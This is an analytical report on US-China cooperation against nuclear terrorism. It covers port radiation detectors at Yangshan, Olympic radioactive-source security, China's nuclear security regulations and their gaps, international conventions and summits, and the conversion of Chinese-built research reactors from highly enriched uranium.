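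GAO was less convincing when it treated China's use of Chinese-made detectors as a sign of weak commitment. A customs service can more easily repair and replace domestically made detectors, and China later installed many more. GAO's auditors also visited eight ports in five other countries but none in China, so their findings about Yangshan depend on documents and on interviews with American officials.

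The NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendations. According to GAO, they adopted written procedures for coordinating Megaports and CSI in December 2012. The NNSA also began counting the ports and other sites that partner countries were sustaining. This was better than counting installations, but it still did not measure how well the detectors caught smuggled material.

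### The law on scanning every container

During the same years, officials in Washington argued over whether to scan all containers or only suspicious ones. In July 2007 Congress passed a law requiring every container bound for the United States to go through imaging and radiation detection at a foreign port before loading. President Bush signed it on August 3. The deadline was July 2012, but the law let the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone it for two years at a time. Secretary Janet Napolitano postponed it in 2012, and her successor postponed it again.

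Supporters of the law distrusted CSI's selection of containers because a single missed container could carry a bomb, and a careful smuggler would make its paperwork look ordinary. Opponents included shipping companies, foreign governments and much of the Department of Homeland Security. They expected delays and high costs, and thought officers would do better to concentrate on the riskiest cargo. Foreign governments also objected to an American law dictating how their ports should operate.

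The two departments tested the idea through the Secure Freight Initiative. In July 2007 Hong Kong agreed to take part, but only at one terminal, as NNSA (2007) announced. The pilots in Southampton and in Busan, South Korea, ended in 2010. By 2012 only Port Qasim in Pakistan remained in the program.

About 17.6% of Yangshan's loaded exports in 2011 were going to the United States, or roughly 2,250 containers a day. The new detectors could have done the required radiation scans for most of them. But the requirement also called for an image of each container, so someone would have had to take and interpret about 2,250 images a day. CSI called for images of only selected containers at the port.

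Even if every container had been scanned, officers would still have depended on paperwork. Scanning would have caught some containers that looked innocent on the manifest, but as long as officers cleared most alarms by reading the shipping documents, a convincing false declaration could still have got a container through. The law would have required enough staff for second inspections as well as enough scanners.

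### Qinhuangdao and the 2013 agreement

China contributed most to the port work through training. In January 2011 the U.S. Department of Energy and Chinese customs agreed to set up a center in Qinhuangdao, a coastal city in Hebei province, to teach customs officers how to use radiation detectors. World Nuclear News' *USA and China cooperate on nuclear security* reported that the NNSA would provide detection equipment and help develop the course materials. The center was separate from the larger nuclear security center near Beijing, which the two governments agreed on that same month.

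China's government planned to have the center ready before the March 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, according to its *National Progress Report on Nuclear Security of the People's Republic of China* (2012), reprinted in Beijing Review. The center opened in September 2012. A regional workshop in January 2014 drew 27 participants, including some from Russia, Malaysia and Singapore. The instructors were experts from the U.S. Department of Energy, Chinese customs, CAEA, Tsinghua University and other Chinese bodies, according to WCO Asia Pacific, the regional branch of the World Customs Organization.

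By early 2016 the center had held 45 courses for more than 1,280 Chinese and foreign officials, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *National Progress Report on Nuclear Security of the People's Republic of China* (2016). Center staff members Zhao, Zhan and Liu wrote in *The practice and exploration of nuclear security education and capacity building* (2020) that Chinese customs had less experience than its American and Russian counterparts, relatively backward equipment and too few trained people.

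In July 2013 the NNSA and Chinese customs signed an agreement to extend detection to more Chinese ports of entry and train more officers, China Brief's *China-US WMD Cooperation* reported. By then the NNSA had stopped planning new Megaports, so the United States could offer more advice than equipment. Disputes over data and costs continued after the signing.

The NNSA then handed the Yangshan system over to Chinese customs, after a three-year transition due to end in December 2014. In its statement on the ceremony, reprinted by the trade news site CBRNE Central, the NNSA promised to continue technical cooperation as China installed detectors elsewhere.

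### Detections and present use

China expanded the network quickly. In 2016, the foreign ministry counted more than 1,000 detectors of various kinds at sea, air, road and rail crossings. It expected soon to scan every container entering or leaving Yangshan and the Dongjiang port in Tianjin, which would answer GAO's complaint about imports. By the end of 2018, Chinese customs had nearly 2,500 portal monitors, Hou and colleagues report. The two totals may cover different equipment, and customs took over the quality inspection agency's port staff in 2018, so the real growth may have been smaller. Even so, China's total is large compared with the about 3,500 monitors that the NNSA had helped install in 56 countries by 2016.

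Even with more detectors, Beijing at first lacked a clear national picture, because most of them worked separately, local staff handled the alarms, and customs had bought more than 20 types from different suppliers. In 2018 customs began testing a national network in Shanghai and Urumqi. Frontline officers would record how they dealt with each alarm, and headquarters could see the results, which was the kind of information that GAO had wanted the NNSA to have.

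It is much less clear what the detectors have caught. NNSA officials told GAO in 2012 that 13 countries had reported about 155 seizures of radiological material. GAO did not name the countries, and its examples from the ports it visited were discarded medical isotopes, contaminated scrap metal and cargo from Japan after the Fukushima accident. The Yangshan detectors had then been operating for less than a year. Hou and colleagues write that customs headquarters shares "typical seizure cases" with local offices, which suggests that Chinese officers have found illicit material, but they do not say what was found or how often. The detectors may also have deterred smugglers, but NNSA officials said they could not easily measure deterrence.

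There is little evidence of how the equipment has been used since about 2020. Yangshan has become busier, handling more than 28 million twenty-foot container units in 2025, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Yangshan Deep-Water Port sustains world-leading operational efficiency*. The legal basis for American involvement has mostly lapsed. The U.S. Department of Energy's database entry *Memorandum of Understanding among the General Administration of Customs*, which appears to describe the 2005 port agreement, has the status "expired." The department still lists the memorandum on the Qinhuangdao center as active, but this does not prove that work continues.

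## Radioactive sources at the 2008 Beijing Olympics and China's domestic reforms

Before the Beijing Olympics of August 2008, the United States and China tried to prevent the theft of strong radioactive sources in three host cities (Beijing, Tianjin and Qingdao) by guarding or removing them. Port detectors, by contrast, can find nuclear material only after someone has taken it. The Olympic work also went much faster than the port project, taking less than two years from the first discussions in November 2006 to the last security upgrade in May 2008. The Games set a deadline that neither government could move, and the sites were civilian.

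### What the two countries secured

The strongest civilian sources in a large city are usually in irradiators, which sterilize medical supplies or food with cobalt-60, and in teletherapy machines, which treat cancer. The IAEA ranks sources in five categories. An unshielded source in Category 1, the most dangerous, can kill a person who stays close to it for between a few minutes and an hour.

Chong, Zhu and colleagues give the fullest account of the project in *U.S. China Radiological Security Cooperation*. They were the officials and scientists who ran it, so their paper is not independent, unlike GAO's audit of the ports. It describes two joint groups, one on physical protection, led by Sandia and CIAE, and one that removed disused sources, led by Los Alamos and China's State Environmental Protection Agency. The groups chose sites near Olympic venues that had strong sources. Upgrades went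 to sites including an irradiation company in Qingdao and the dangerous goods warehouse at Beijing's airport (Pregenzer 2011, *Developing Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*).

The specialists first agreed on a design basis threat, the attack a site must be able to resist. They then studied how well each site could detect, delay and respond to such an attack. If a thief needs six minutes after setting off an alarm to reach a source and carry it away, and the police need ten minutes to arrive, the site needs stronger barriers or a sensor farther out that gives an earlier warning. More police would help only if they came sooner. Typical upgrades were infrared sensors, switches on doors and windows, alarm buttons for staff, and electronic entry controls.

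The removal group first removed 285 sources from nine facilities in and around Beijing, including a teletherapy head from an abandoned hospital. It then removed two more teletherapy heads, thousands of small sources, and 52 strong cobalt-60 sources from two irradiators. The material went to temporary storage sites run by provincial environmental bureaus.

| | Pilot in Beijing, 2007 | Expansion to three cities, 2007–2008 | Total |
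|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities with new security | 4, at 2 sites | 7, at 6 sites | 11, at 8 sites |
| Places from which sources were removed | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The 11 upgraded facilities held more than 7 million curies, and the removed sources totaled more than 32,000 curies. (One curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) Hecker gives the same figures for the upgrades, though the 13 removal sites he counts cover only the second phase. He probably took the numbers from the laboratories, so he only weakly confirms them. Pregenzer counts seven upgraded sites, which may be the number planned for the expansion.

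According to NNSA's *GTRI* (2008), the agency had secured more than 750 radiological sites worldwide by October 2008, containing over 20 million curies. If those figures include the eight Chinese sites, about 1% of the sites held a third of the radioactivity. That could be right, because one of the eight was a factory that made radioactive sources and others were large irradiators.

The removed sources contained less than half a percent as much radioactivity as the guarded ones, so nearly all of the dangerous material stayed in place, behind better locks and alarms. Removal still mattered because disused sources are often left unguarded. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a teletherapy source of about 1,400 curies from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died.

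### Searches and exercises at the Games

China also prepared in case someone brought radioactive material to the Games. The IAEA's *Joint Actions Helping to Bolster Nuclear Security* reports that agency staff spent 18 months helping Chinese police, intelligence officers and bomb squads add radiological threats to their plans. Sacchetti's *Security at the Olympics* (2008) shows a training exercise at the main stadium.

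The Washington Times (2008) reported that the United States had also sent a secret team of about ten specialists to search for radioactive material in Beijing. Unnamed American officials told the newspaper that Chinese intelligence expected any attack to involve a radiological device. The Energy Department declined to comment, and the IAEA said nobody had issued a specific warning. Some American counterintelligence officials disliked the deployment because of China's past nuclear espionage.

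No radiological attack took place at the Games, but this is poor evidence that the precautions worked, since no plot is publicly known either. China wanted more of the same work afterwards, which is a better sign of the precautions' value. *U.S.-China Radiological Source Security Project* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) describes the work's extension to numerous provinces. According to Pregenzer, the two governments agreed in March 2011 to set up a new working group on radioactive sources.

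### Why China took part

Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first thought nuclear terrorism was improbable and mainly a foreign problem. But in January 2004 Hu Side, the former director of CAEP, told Hecker that he was especially interested in working together against possible terrorism at the Olympics. Even a Chinese official who thought terrorism was mostly a foreign problem could worry about an event that would bring foreign leaders, athletes and television crews to Beijing.

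Ten years later, about 25 American and Chinese specialists compared views at a meeting in Washington. Santoro and Cossa (2014) report in *Strengthening US-China Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific* that the Americans were generally still more worried about nuclear terrorism. But the gap had narrowed, and China had paid much more attention to nuclear security since the Games. Part of the remaining difference was in how the two sides reasoned about nuclear crises in general. The Chinese tended to focus on how likely a crisis was, while the Americans gave as much weight to how bad it would be.

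The NNSA paid for that meeting, and people who attend such meetings already take the subject seriously. In *China's Nuclear Security*, Hui Zhang (2016) found much more doubt in the wider Chinese nuclear industry. Many experts still thought terrorists had almost no chance of getting fissile material in China and making a bomb from it. A significant number of senior officials believed existing security was good enough because it had worked for 50 years.

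If many of the people responsible doubted the threat, China must have had other reasons to act. The Chinese experts Zhang interviewed emphasized international standing. China had made pledges and wanted to look like a responsible power. Because Washington cared so much about nuclear terrorism, working on it was also a way to improve relations with the United States.

According to a US embassy cable from January 2010, published as Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010), Wu Haitao of China's foreign ministry told a visiting NNSA admiral that American and IAEA training before the Olympics had been very helpful. He called nuclear safety and security China's top priority as it rapidly built more nuclear power plants. CAEA officials admired the NNSA's ability to identify isotopes quickly and treat radiation injuries, and asked for detailed talks between medical teams. The embassy suspected that CAEA, left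 short of staff by a 2008 government reorganization, also wanted a prominent agreement with the United States to help it regain influence in Beijing.

The officials' interest in American expertise was specific enough to be credible, although they had reason to praise the help they had already received if they wanted more. The concern about nuclear power is also plausible, because China had 30 reactors running and 24 under construction by February 2016, and Zhang points out that a nuclear attack even in another country could turn the public and investors against the industry.

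Fear of attacks at home became more important later. In October 2013 attackers drove a car into a crowd in Tiananmen Square, and in March 2014 attackers with knives killed 29 civilians at a railway station in Kunming. The authorities blamed separatists from Xinjiang. These attacks came too late to explain the Olympics project, and neither targeted a nuclear site. They may help explain why President Xi Jinping made nuclear security part of the national security system in April 2014, but the timing also fits the Nuclear Security Summit held that March.

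On this evidence, China's international standing and its relationship with Washington were the main reasons the cooperation began, and the Olympics set a deadline for acting on what had been a general concern. The growth of nuclear power then gave China a reason to continue that did not depend on the United States.

### New rules after 2008

China's nuclear security requirements come in four tiers: laws, State Council regulations, departmental rules, and guidelines. The higher tiers are harder to change, so most updates were at the bottom. When Zhang wrote in 2016, the main regulations on nuclear material still dated from 1987 and the rules for applying them from 1990, and neither mentioned nuclear terrorism.

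The most important change came in 2008, when China's National Nuclear Safety Administration, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, issued guidelines on physical protection. Before the September 11 attacks, Chinese plants had prepared mainly for accidents and natural disasters. Under the guidelines, each operator was to adopt a design basis threat that included outsiders, insiders, and both working together, and to look for and correct weaknesses in its defenses. Guidelines are not legally binding, but according to Zhang, operators consider them compulsory.

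Guarding depends on how much material a site holds. The 1990 rules set these minimum levels, with higher thresholds for LEU:

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 | Main protection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Two complete barriers, round-the-clock armed guards, and a vault that two people must open together |
| II | 10 g to 2 kg | 1 to 5 kg | Two barriers, one of them complete, a strong room or solid container, alarms, and armed guards or assigned staff day and night |
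| III | 10 g or less | 10 g to 1 kg | One complete barrier, and assigned staff or a security container |

A Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, with about 1 kg of highly enriched uranium, fell into Category III. Its fuel was weapons-usable but had the weakest protection of the three categories, which was one reason to replace it.

Chinese regulators told Zhang that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security equipment between 2010 and 2016. Power plants installed radiation detectors, cameras and biometric entry systems. In July 2014 CAEA inspected the Daya Bay nuclear plant without warning, though it did not publish the results. CAEA created its own technical center in 2011. Until then it had depended mainly on CIAE, one of the institutes it regulated, for technical advice.

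New laws came more slowly. A national security law of July 2015 called for better protection of nuclear material, and a counterterrorism law followed that December. The Nuclear Safety Law, which took effect in January 2018, requires operators to guard against theft and sabotage. Zhang had expected China to pass its first Atomic Energy Law in 2016, but the legislature adopted it only in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

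### The gaps that Zhang found

Zhang's assessment relies heavily on unnamed Chinese specialists and regulators, so outsiders cannot easily check it. But many of his sources worked inside the system and described failures that official reports leave out.

Zhang's main criticism was that China had no national design basis threat. Each operator defined its own, taking account of local conditions. Operators bear the cost of their defenses, so they have a reason to assume weak attackers. Li Ganjie, who then headed the safety administration, warned in 2008 that plants designed this way might not withstand a large, well-organized group with powerful weapons. Zhang proposed a national minimum that would include a well-placed insider and a trained, well-armed group able to split into more than one team. He did not expect the Nuclear Safety Law or the Atomic Energy Law to resolve the problem.

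China also did not require force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to defeat the guards at a working plant. The IAEA recommends them, and in the United States they have often revealed problems that tests of single components missed. China held large national exercises in 2009 and 2015, but they rehearsed the response to nuclear accidents. It planned to hold force-on-force exercises at special training sites, which would give guards practice but would not show whether any real plant could stop an attack.

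Accounting was weakest where plants handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid. China tested a pilot plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel in December 2010. Operations stopped after ten days, and a very high percentage of the material was unaccounted for. Zhang does not suggest that anyone stole it, because some of the difference always comes from imprecise measurement. The same problem grows with the size of the plant. China was preparing a plant to process 200 metric tons of fuel a year. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, and Zhang puts the typical measurement uncertainty at about 1% of the plutonium processed:

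200,000 kg of fuel × 1% plutonium × 1% uncertainty = 20 kg of plutonium a year

That is ten times the Category I threshold. An insider who took a little at a time could stay within the margin of error, so a plant of this size also needs cameras, exit detectors and close monitoring of the process.

Some failures came mainly from people's conduct rather than technology. A Chinese regulator told Zhang that guards at enrichment plants had sometimes switched off the detectors at the exits to make them last longer. Some operators hid faults to protect their records. Corruption was also a worry because the former head of the China National Nuclear Corporation had gone to prison for bribery. None of the corruption cases Zhang lists involved an attempt to steal or sell nuclear material, but they showed that senior people in the industry would break the law for money.

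In 2016 China had no specific rules on cybersecurity at nuclear plants. *China's Nuclear Spent Fuel Management and Nuclear Security Issues* (Zhang 2017) still recommended better cybersecurity, physical protection and defenses against insiders.

### China in the NTI index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, publishes the best-known comparison of countries' nuclear security, an index that scores them from 0 to 100. One ranking covers the risk of theft in countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material, and another covers the risk of sabotage at nuclear facilities. NTI (2023) also reviewed policies on radioactive sources in 175 countries and Taiwan, but did not score them.

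The index assesses laws, commitments and national conditions, but NTI does not inspect plants. It invites governments to check its data and says 26 of 49 did so for the 2023 edition.

China scored 64 on NTI's index in 2014 and ranked 20th of the 25 countries with weapons-usable material, Beijing Review (2014) reported. The United States and Britain tied for 11th. In 2016 China ranked 19th, just below Russia, according to Zhang. The change of one place means little because one country had left the list and NTI had begun to count cybersecurity, where China was weak.

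Chinese experts told Beijing Review that the index had "unscientific defects." Zhang attributes China's low score largely to its secrecy. A well-guarded plant adds little to the score if the government publishes nothing about how it guards plants, so the score is better evidence of China's openness than of its physical security. Secrecy is still a weakness, because other countries cannot rely on protection they know nothing about.

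The United States has since become a less obvious model. NTI's *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026) reported a "historic lapse" in leadership by both countries. NTI's *What the data shows* criticizes three executive orders from 2025 for undermining the US nuclear regulator's political independence.

### Which changes owed most to American help

The clearest results of American help are the equipment at the eight Olympic sites and the removal of disused sources, though China would have done some of this work alone. In June 2007 its Ministry of Public Security issued requirements for places with radioactive sources. When the joint team toured facilities in Beijing that October, two were already installing basic upgrades to comply. Chong and colleagues add that the new rules made other facilities more willing to join the project. The project had begun seven months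 before the ministry issued the rules, so it might have influenced them, but Chong and colleagues do not claim that it did.

The ministry's rules listed the equipment that each type of facility had to have. The American specialists' method was instead to define an attack and then test whether the whole system could stop it. They taught this method in Beijing in 2007, and the safety administration adopted a version of it in its guidelines in 2008. Zhang writes that later workshops with the United States and others improved it. But the IAEA was promoting the same ideas and helped develop the 2007 course, so China might well have adopted the method without American help, though probably later.

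Other changes had mainly domestic causes. China revised its nuclear emergency plans after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the 2015 security laws covered far more than nuclear material. China also had dozens of new reactors to protect and would probably have bought better alarms and cameras in any case.

American influence was weakest on measures that would have imposed new duties on Chinese operators. Hosting a workshop or accepting equipment committed them to little. After more than a decade of cooperation, China required neither a national design basis threat, which could have forced operators to pay for stronger defenses, nor mock attacks, which could have exposed their failures.

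## China in the global agreements against nuclear terrorism

China took on more formal duties through international agreements than through its bilateral dealings with the United States. Between 2004 and 2010 it voted for a binding Security Council resolution, joined a partnership led by the United States and Russia, and ratified two conventions. It could meet nearly all of these duties through its own laws and officials. It refused to join the one American-led effort that involved stopping ships at sea.

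| Framework | What it involves | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Protecting civilian material and facilities from theft and sabotage | Ratified in September 2009, with a reservation on disputes |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Making nuclear terrorism a crime, and prosecuting or extraditing suspects | Ratified in November 2010, with a similar reservation |
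| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | Laws and controls to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | Voted for it in April 2004 |
| IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database | Voluntary reports of lost, stolen or smuggled material | Takes part |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Eight non-binding principles, exercises and workshops | Attended the founding meeting in October 2006 |
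| Nuclear Security Summits | Voluntary pledges by national leaders | Attended all four |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Intercepting suspect shipments | Never joined |

### The two conventions

China joined the original physical protection convention in February 1989, according to its Foreign Ministry. The convention set protection standards only for nuclear material in international transport. Because a thief is more likely to find material in a plant or storeroom, the parties agreed in 2005 on an amendment that also covers material in domestic use, storage and transport, and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The amended convention does not cover military stocks, but *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025) calls it the only binding international agreement that requires countries to protect their civilian nuclear material and facilities.

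The amended text lists fundamental principles, which each country applies as far as it finds reasonable and practicable. It gives no figures for guards or barriers. When Belgium ratified, it declared that it considers the principles guidelines, not legal obligations in themselves. One principle is that protection should be based on the government's current evaluation of the threat. China ratified in 2009, but Zhang found in 2016 that the country still left each operator to define its own design basis threat.

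The nuclear terrorism convention requires its parties to outlaw acts such as possessing radioactive material with intent to kill or attacking a nuclear facility, and to prosecute or extradite anyone they find who is accused of such an act. China signed the treaty on September 14, 2005, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it on November 8, 2010, according to the United Nations' official record, *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, which lists 127 parties.

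The United States had pressed other countries hardest on nuclear terrorism, but it ratified both treaties only in 2015, after Congress passed the necessary criminal laws. China had ratified the first almost six years earlier and the second almost five years earlier.

Both treaties allow one party to take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and China's reservations reject both procedures. Overheid.nl's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a Dutch government treaty record, shows that China extended its reservation on the physical protection convention to Macao in 2018. Such reservations are common. Israel, Pakistan and Singapore made similar ones to the same convention, as did Argentina and Algeria to the nuclear terrorism treaty. China must still protect its nuclear material and prosecute offenders, but no other government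 can take it to court for failing to, and neither treaty has any other means of enforcement.

### Resolution 1540 and the incident database

Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, unlike a treaty, which binds only the countries that join it. The Council adopted it in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids governments to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to pass laws against such activity, account for and physically protect weapons-related materials, and maintain border and export controls.

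China, which could have vetoed the resolution, voted for it after American diplomats gave in to China's insistence that they drop a reference to interdicting shipments. The final text calls only for "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law. China submitted a report on its implementation of the resolution in October 2004 and an addendum in September 2005, according to a country summary by NTI. In 2015, China hosted a course in Qingdao for the officials responsible for the resolution in Asian and Pacific countries.

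The IAEA's database, which dates from 1995, is voluntary. A contact point in each participating country reports thefts, losses and other cases in which nuclear or radioactive material has escaped control. About 145 countries take part, and they have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Only about 350 of these had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA publishes totals but not what each country reported, because governments would otherwise be less willing to admit failures, so the public cannot learn from the database how much China has reported or whether the detectors at Yangshan have found anything.

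### The Global Initiative

Presidents Bush and Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in St. Petersburg on July 15, 2006. Countries joined by sending the co-chairs, the United States and Russia, a letter endorsing eight principles. These principles largely overlapped with Resolution 1540, with more on detection, emergency response and information sharing, but were not legally binding. China was one of 13 countries at the first meeting, in Rabat that October, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*.

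The initiative's partners mostly ran exercises. In 2008, Kazakhstan and eight other countries rehearsed the response to terrorists seizing a nuclear facility near Almaty. In 2012, Canada hosted an exercise on a dirty bomb threat that also examined why governments fail to share information. By 2016, the initiative had 86 member countries and had held nearly 80 activities, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative*.

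China Brief reported in 2014 that China had belonged to the initiative's leadership group for several years. But China seems to have attended far more events than it hosted. NTI's log of meetings and exercises up to 2019 includes none in China, though the log is incomplete and omits the emergency response workshop in Beijing in December 2007.

### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Every participant had to accept each summit's communiqué, so the communiqués were cautious. To go further, leaders announced voluntary national pledges, and their governments reported their progress at the next summit. Groups of countries also made joint commitments, known as gift baskets, without waiting for the rest to agree.

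China's main national pledges concerned projects it was already discussing with the United States. President Hu Jintao proposed a nuclear security training center in 2010. By the Seoul summit, China had also promised to convert a research reactor from highly enriched uranium fuel and to use the experience to help other countries do the same.

China was slower to join gift baskets. The summits had produced at least 11 by March 2015, on subjects such as transport security, nuclear smuggling and information security, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). In one, countries promised to build the intent of IAEA recommendations into their national rules and to invite outside reviews. China joined it in 2016. Thirty-five countries had signed in 2014, but China, Russia, India and Pakistan had not. Miles Pomper and Sanjana Gogna, in a chapter of Santoro (2022), *Next Steps for the US-China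 Strategic Nuclear Relationship*, instead date China's signature to 2014, and they mention no other gift basket that China joined before 2016. By their count, China signed six gift baskets in 2016. In 2017 it let an IAEA team review its physical protection.

The summits had measurable results elsewhere. According to Neakrase's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026), 15 countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years, but only two have done so since the summits ended in 2016. Some of the 15 might have acted anyway, but the sharp drop afterward suggests that the summits made a difference.

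### Why China stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States had to release the cargo because it had no legal grounds to seize it. In May 2003, President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to make such interceptions easier. Participants promise to search suspect ships that fly their own flag or enter their ports and waters, and to consider letting other countries board their ships. More than 100 countries, including Russia, have endorsed the initiative.

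Chinese officials said they shared the aim but doubted that intercepting ships was legal. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. The law of the sea allows exceptions for piracy and a few other cases, but not for carrying weapons material. Foreign ships also have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters. China feared that participants would go beyond these rules based on their own intelligence. It had reason to distrust such intelligence, because in 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and a search in Saudi Arabia found none.

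The United States replied that participants act only within existing law and normally ask the flag country for consent before boarding a ship. It signed boarding agreements with Liberia and Panama, where a large share of the world's merchant ships are registered. This answers much of the legal objection, at least on paper.

China also had political reasons, since North Korea, its neighbor and ally, was an obvious target. Pacific Forum's *Toward a US-China strategic partnership on nonproliferation and nuclear security*, which drew on workshops held from 2014 to 2016, found that Chinese participants considered nonproliferation "important, but not urgent." Cooperation on nuclear security was easier than cooperation on nonproliferation.

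Still, China's legal position was fairly consistent. It accepted inspections that the Security Council ordered or its own officers carried out, but opposed leaving the decision to a US-led group of countries. In March 2016 it voted for a Security Council resolution requiring countries to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea through their territory. It had earlier agreed to examine containers that American officers pointed out at Chinese ports, because Chinese customs did the searching.

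### What international cover added to the bilateral work

China and the United States could sign a convention or endorse a summit statement without vouching for each other's conduct, so these agreements avoided the argument over the past that had kept China's weapons scientists away. According to China Brief, the summits also gave Beijing an easy way to cooperate with the United States and others on an aim that nobody opposed.

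The IAEA's technical standards belonged to no single country, so a Chinese regulator could adopt the design basis threat, for example, as international practice. That was probably easier to defend at home than copying the Americans.

The summits' effect as deadlines is easier to trace. The amended convention could not take effect until two-thirds of the parties to the original had ratified it. Eleven countries ratified it between March 11 and April 8, 2016, in the weeks around the last summit, and it entered into force on May 8. In China, the customs training center at Qinhuangdao missed its deadline, the Seoul summit, by about six months, a short delay compared with the years the port detectors took. The larger center near Beijing opened in the month the last summit began.

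Working through wider groups also exposed the cooperation to disputes that did not involve China. Russia refused to attend the 2016 summit, and its dispute with the United States later stopped the Global Initiative.

### The frameworks in 2026

As late as June 2019, Putin praised the Global Initiative's members for cooperating "despite a difficult global situation," in a message quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the initiative paused all official meetings "until further notice" and has not resumed them.

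The United States and Romania organized a substitute for the Global Initiative, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, which met in Bucharest in November 2024. *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)* (Laili, 2025) reports that more than 200 people from 63 countries attended. The Global Initiative had been useful partly because its members were not all like-minded, but Al Jubair (2024) describes the forum as a gathering of like-minded countries and reports that only the two hosts and 29 partners backed its joint statement.

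The legal agreements remain in force, but governments pay them less attention. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Holgate (2025) finds that most of the summits' joint commitments are dormant. Holgate helped run the summits for Obama, so she has a stake in their legacy, but she gives specific evidence. The IAEA carried out only three physical protection reviews in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. The Security Council has extended the mandate of the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 to 2032, but disputes among the Council's permanent members, who include China and the United States, have hampered the committee's experts. At the IAEA's 2024 nuclear security conference, governments failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration.

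The next major test is the review of the amended convention, which the IAEA plans to hold on April 5–9, 2027. The parties agreed on a substantial document at the first review, held only weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Neakrase proposes reusing that meeting's rules and starting from its final text, which would leave more time to discuss new dangers such as drones and military attacks on nuclear plants. Some governments want to limit the review to a narrow definition of physical protection. If they block consensus, smaller groups of countries could still issue joint statements, as they did at the summits.

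NTI had begun holding regional workshops on the review by early 2026. NTI (2026) reported that American and Chinese experts met near Beijing in July for an unofficial dialogue and discussed how both countries could use the review to show their commitment. Scott Roecker, who leads NTI's work on nuclear materials, suggested that the two countries help others strengthen their nuclear security before the conference.

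## Converting Chinese-built research reactors from highly enriched uranium

Reactor conversion removed weapons-usable material, whereas the conventions and summit pledges called on governments to guard it. Between 2015 and 2018, American and Chinese engineers replaced the highly enriched uranium fuel in three small Chinese-designed reactors, in Beijing, Ghana and Nigeria, and China took back the old fuel from the two African reactors. The results were easier to check than those of the port detectors because IAEA inspectors watched the fuel being packed and sealed. The program then slowed, and at least one of the four remaining reactors, in Syria, still had not received new fuel in 2026.

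### What the reactors do and where China built them

A Miniature Neutron Source Reactor (MNSR) produces neutrons for research and generates no electricity. It gives off 30 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a dozen electric kettles. The core is the size of a large coffee can and sits at the bottom of a pool about six meters deep.

Scientists use the reactors mainly for neutron activation analysis. They lower a sample of soil, ore or food into a tube beside the core, where neutrons make some of its atoms radioactive. Those atoms emit gamma rays at energies that differ by element, so a detector can identify even traces of a metal or pollutant. Scientists also use the reactors to train students and make small amounts of short-lived isotopes.

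CIAE modeled the MNSR on Canadian and American research reactors and has built nine since the mid-1980s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2021), a survey of the world's remaining civilian HEU. Four were in China. The ones in Shanghai and Shandong have shut down, which leaves the prototype in Beijing and a reactor in Shenzhen. The other five went abroad:

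| Country | Site | Started | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Islamabad | 1989 | Still HEU in 2021 |
| Iran | Isfahan | 1994 | HEU when last reported |
| Ghana | Accra | 1995 | LEU since July 2017 |
| Syria | Near Damascus | 1996 | HEU, with conversion talks in June 2026 |
| Nigeria | Zaria | 2004 | LEU since late 2018 |

### One kilogram of weapons-usable uranium

Each original core held about 1 kg of uranium enriched to roughly 90%. Used fuel from a power reactor is radioactive enough to kill an unprotected thief, but an MNSR runs at such low power that its fuel is much less dangerous to handle. Research reactors are also often at universities without high security, according to Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council. Defense News quoted him in *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material out of* (2019), the most detailed account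 of the Nigerian operation.

Nigeria's reactor is at Ahmadu Bello University, in a region with frequent communal violence. The militant group Boko Haram was fighting the army elsewhere in the north. The director of the center that runs the reactor said he did not want "any material that is attractive to terrorists."

A single core would not have been enough for a bomb. The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For HEU this is 25 kg of uranium-235. Ghana's original core held 998 grams:

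0.998 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 4%

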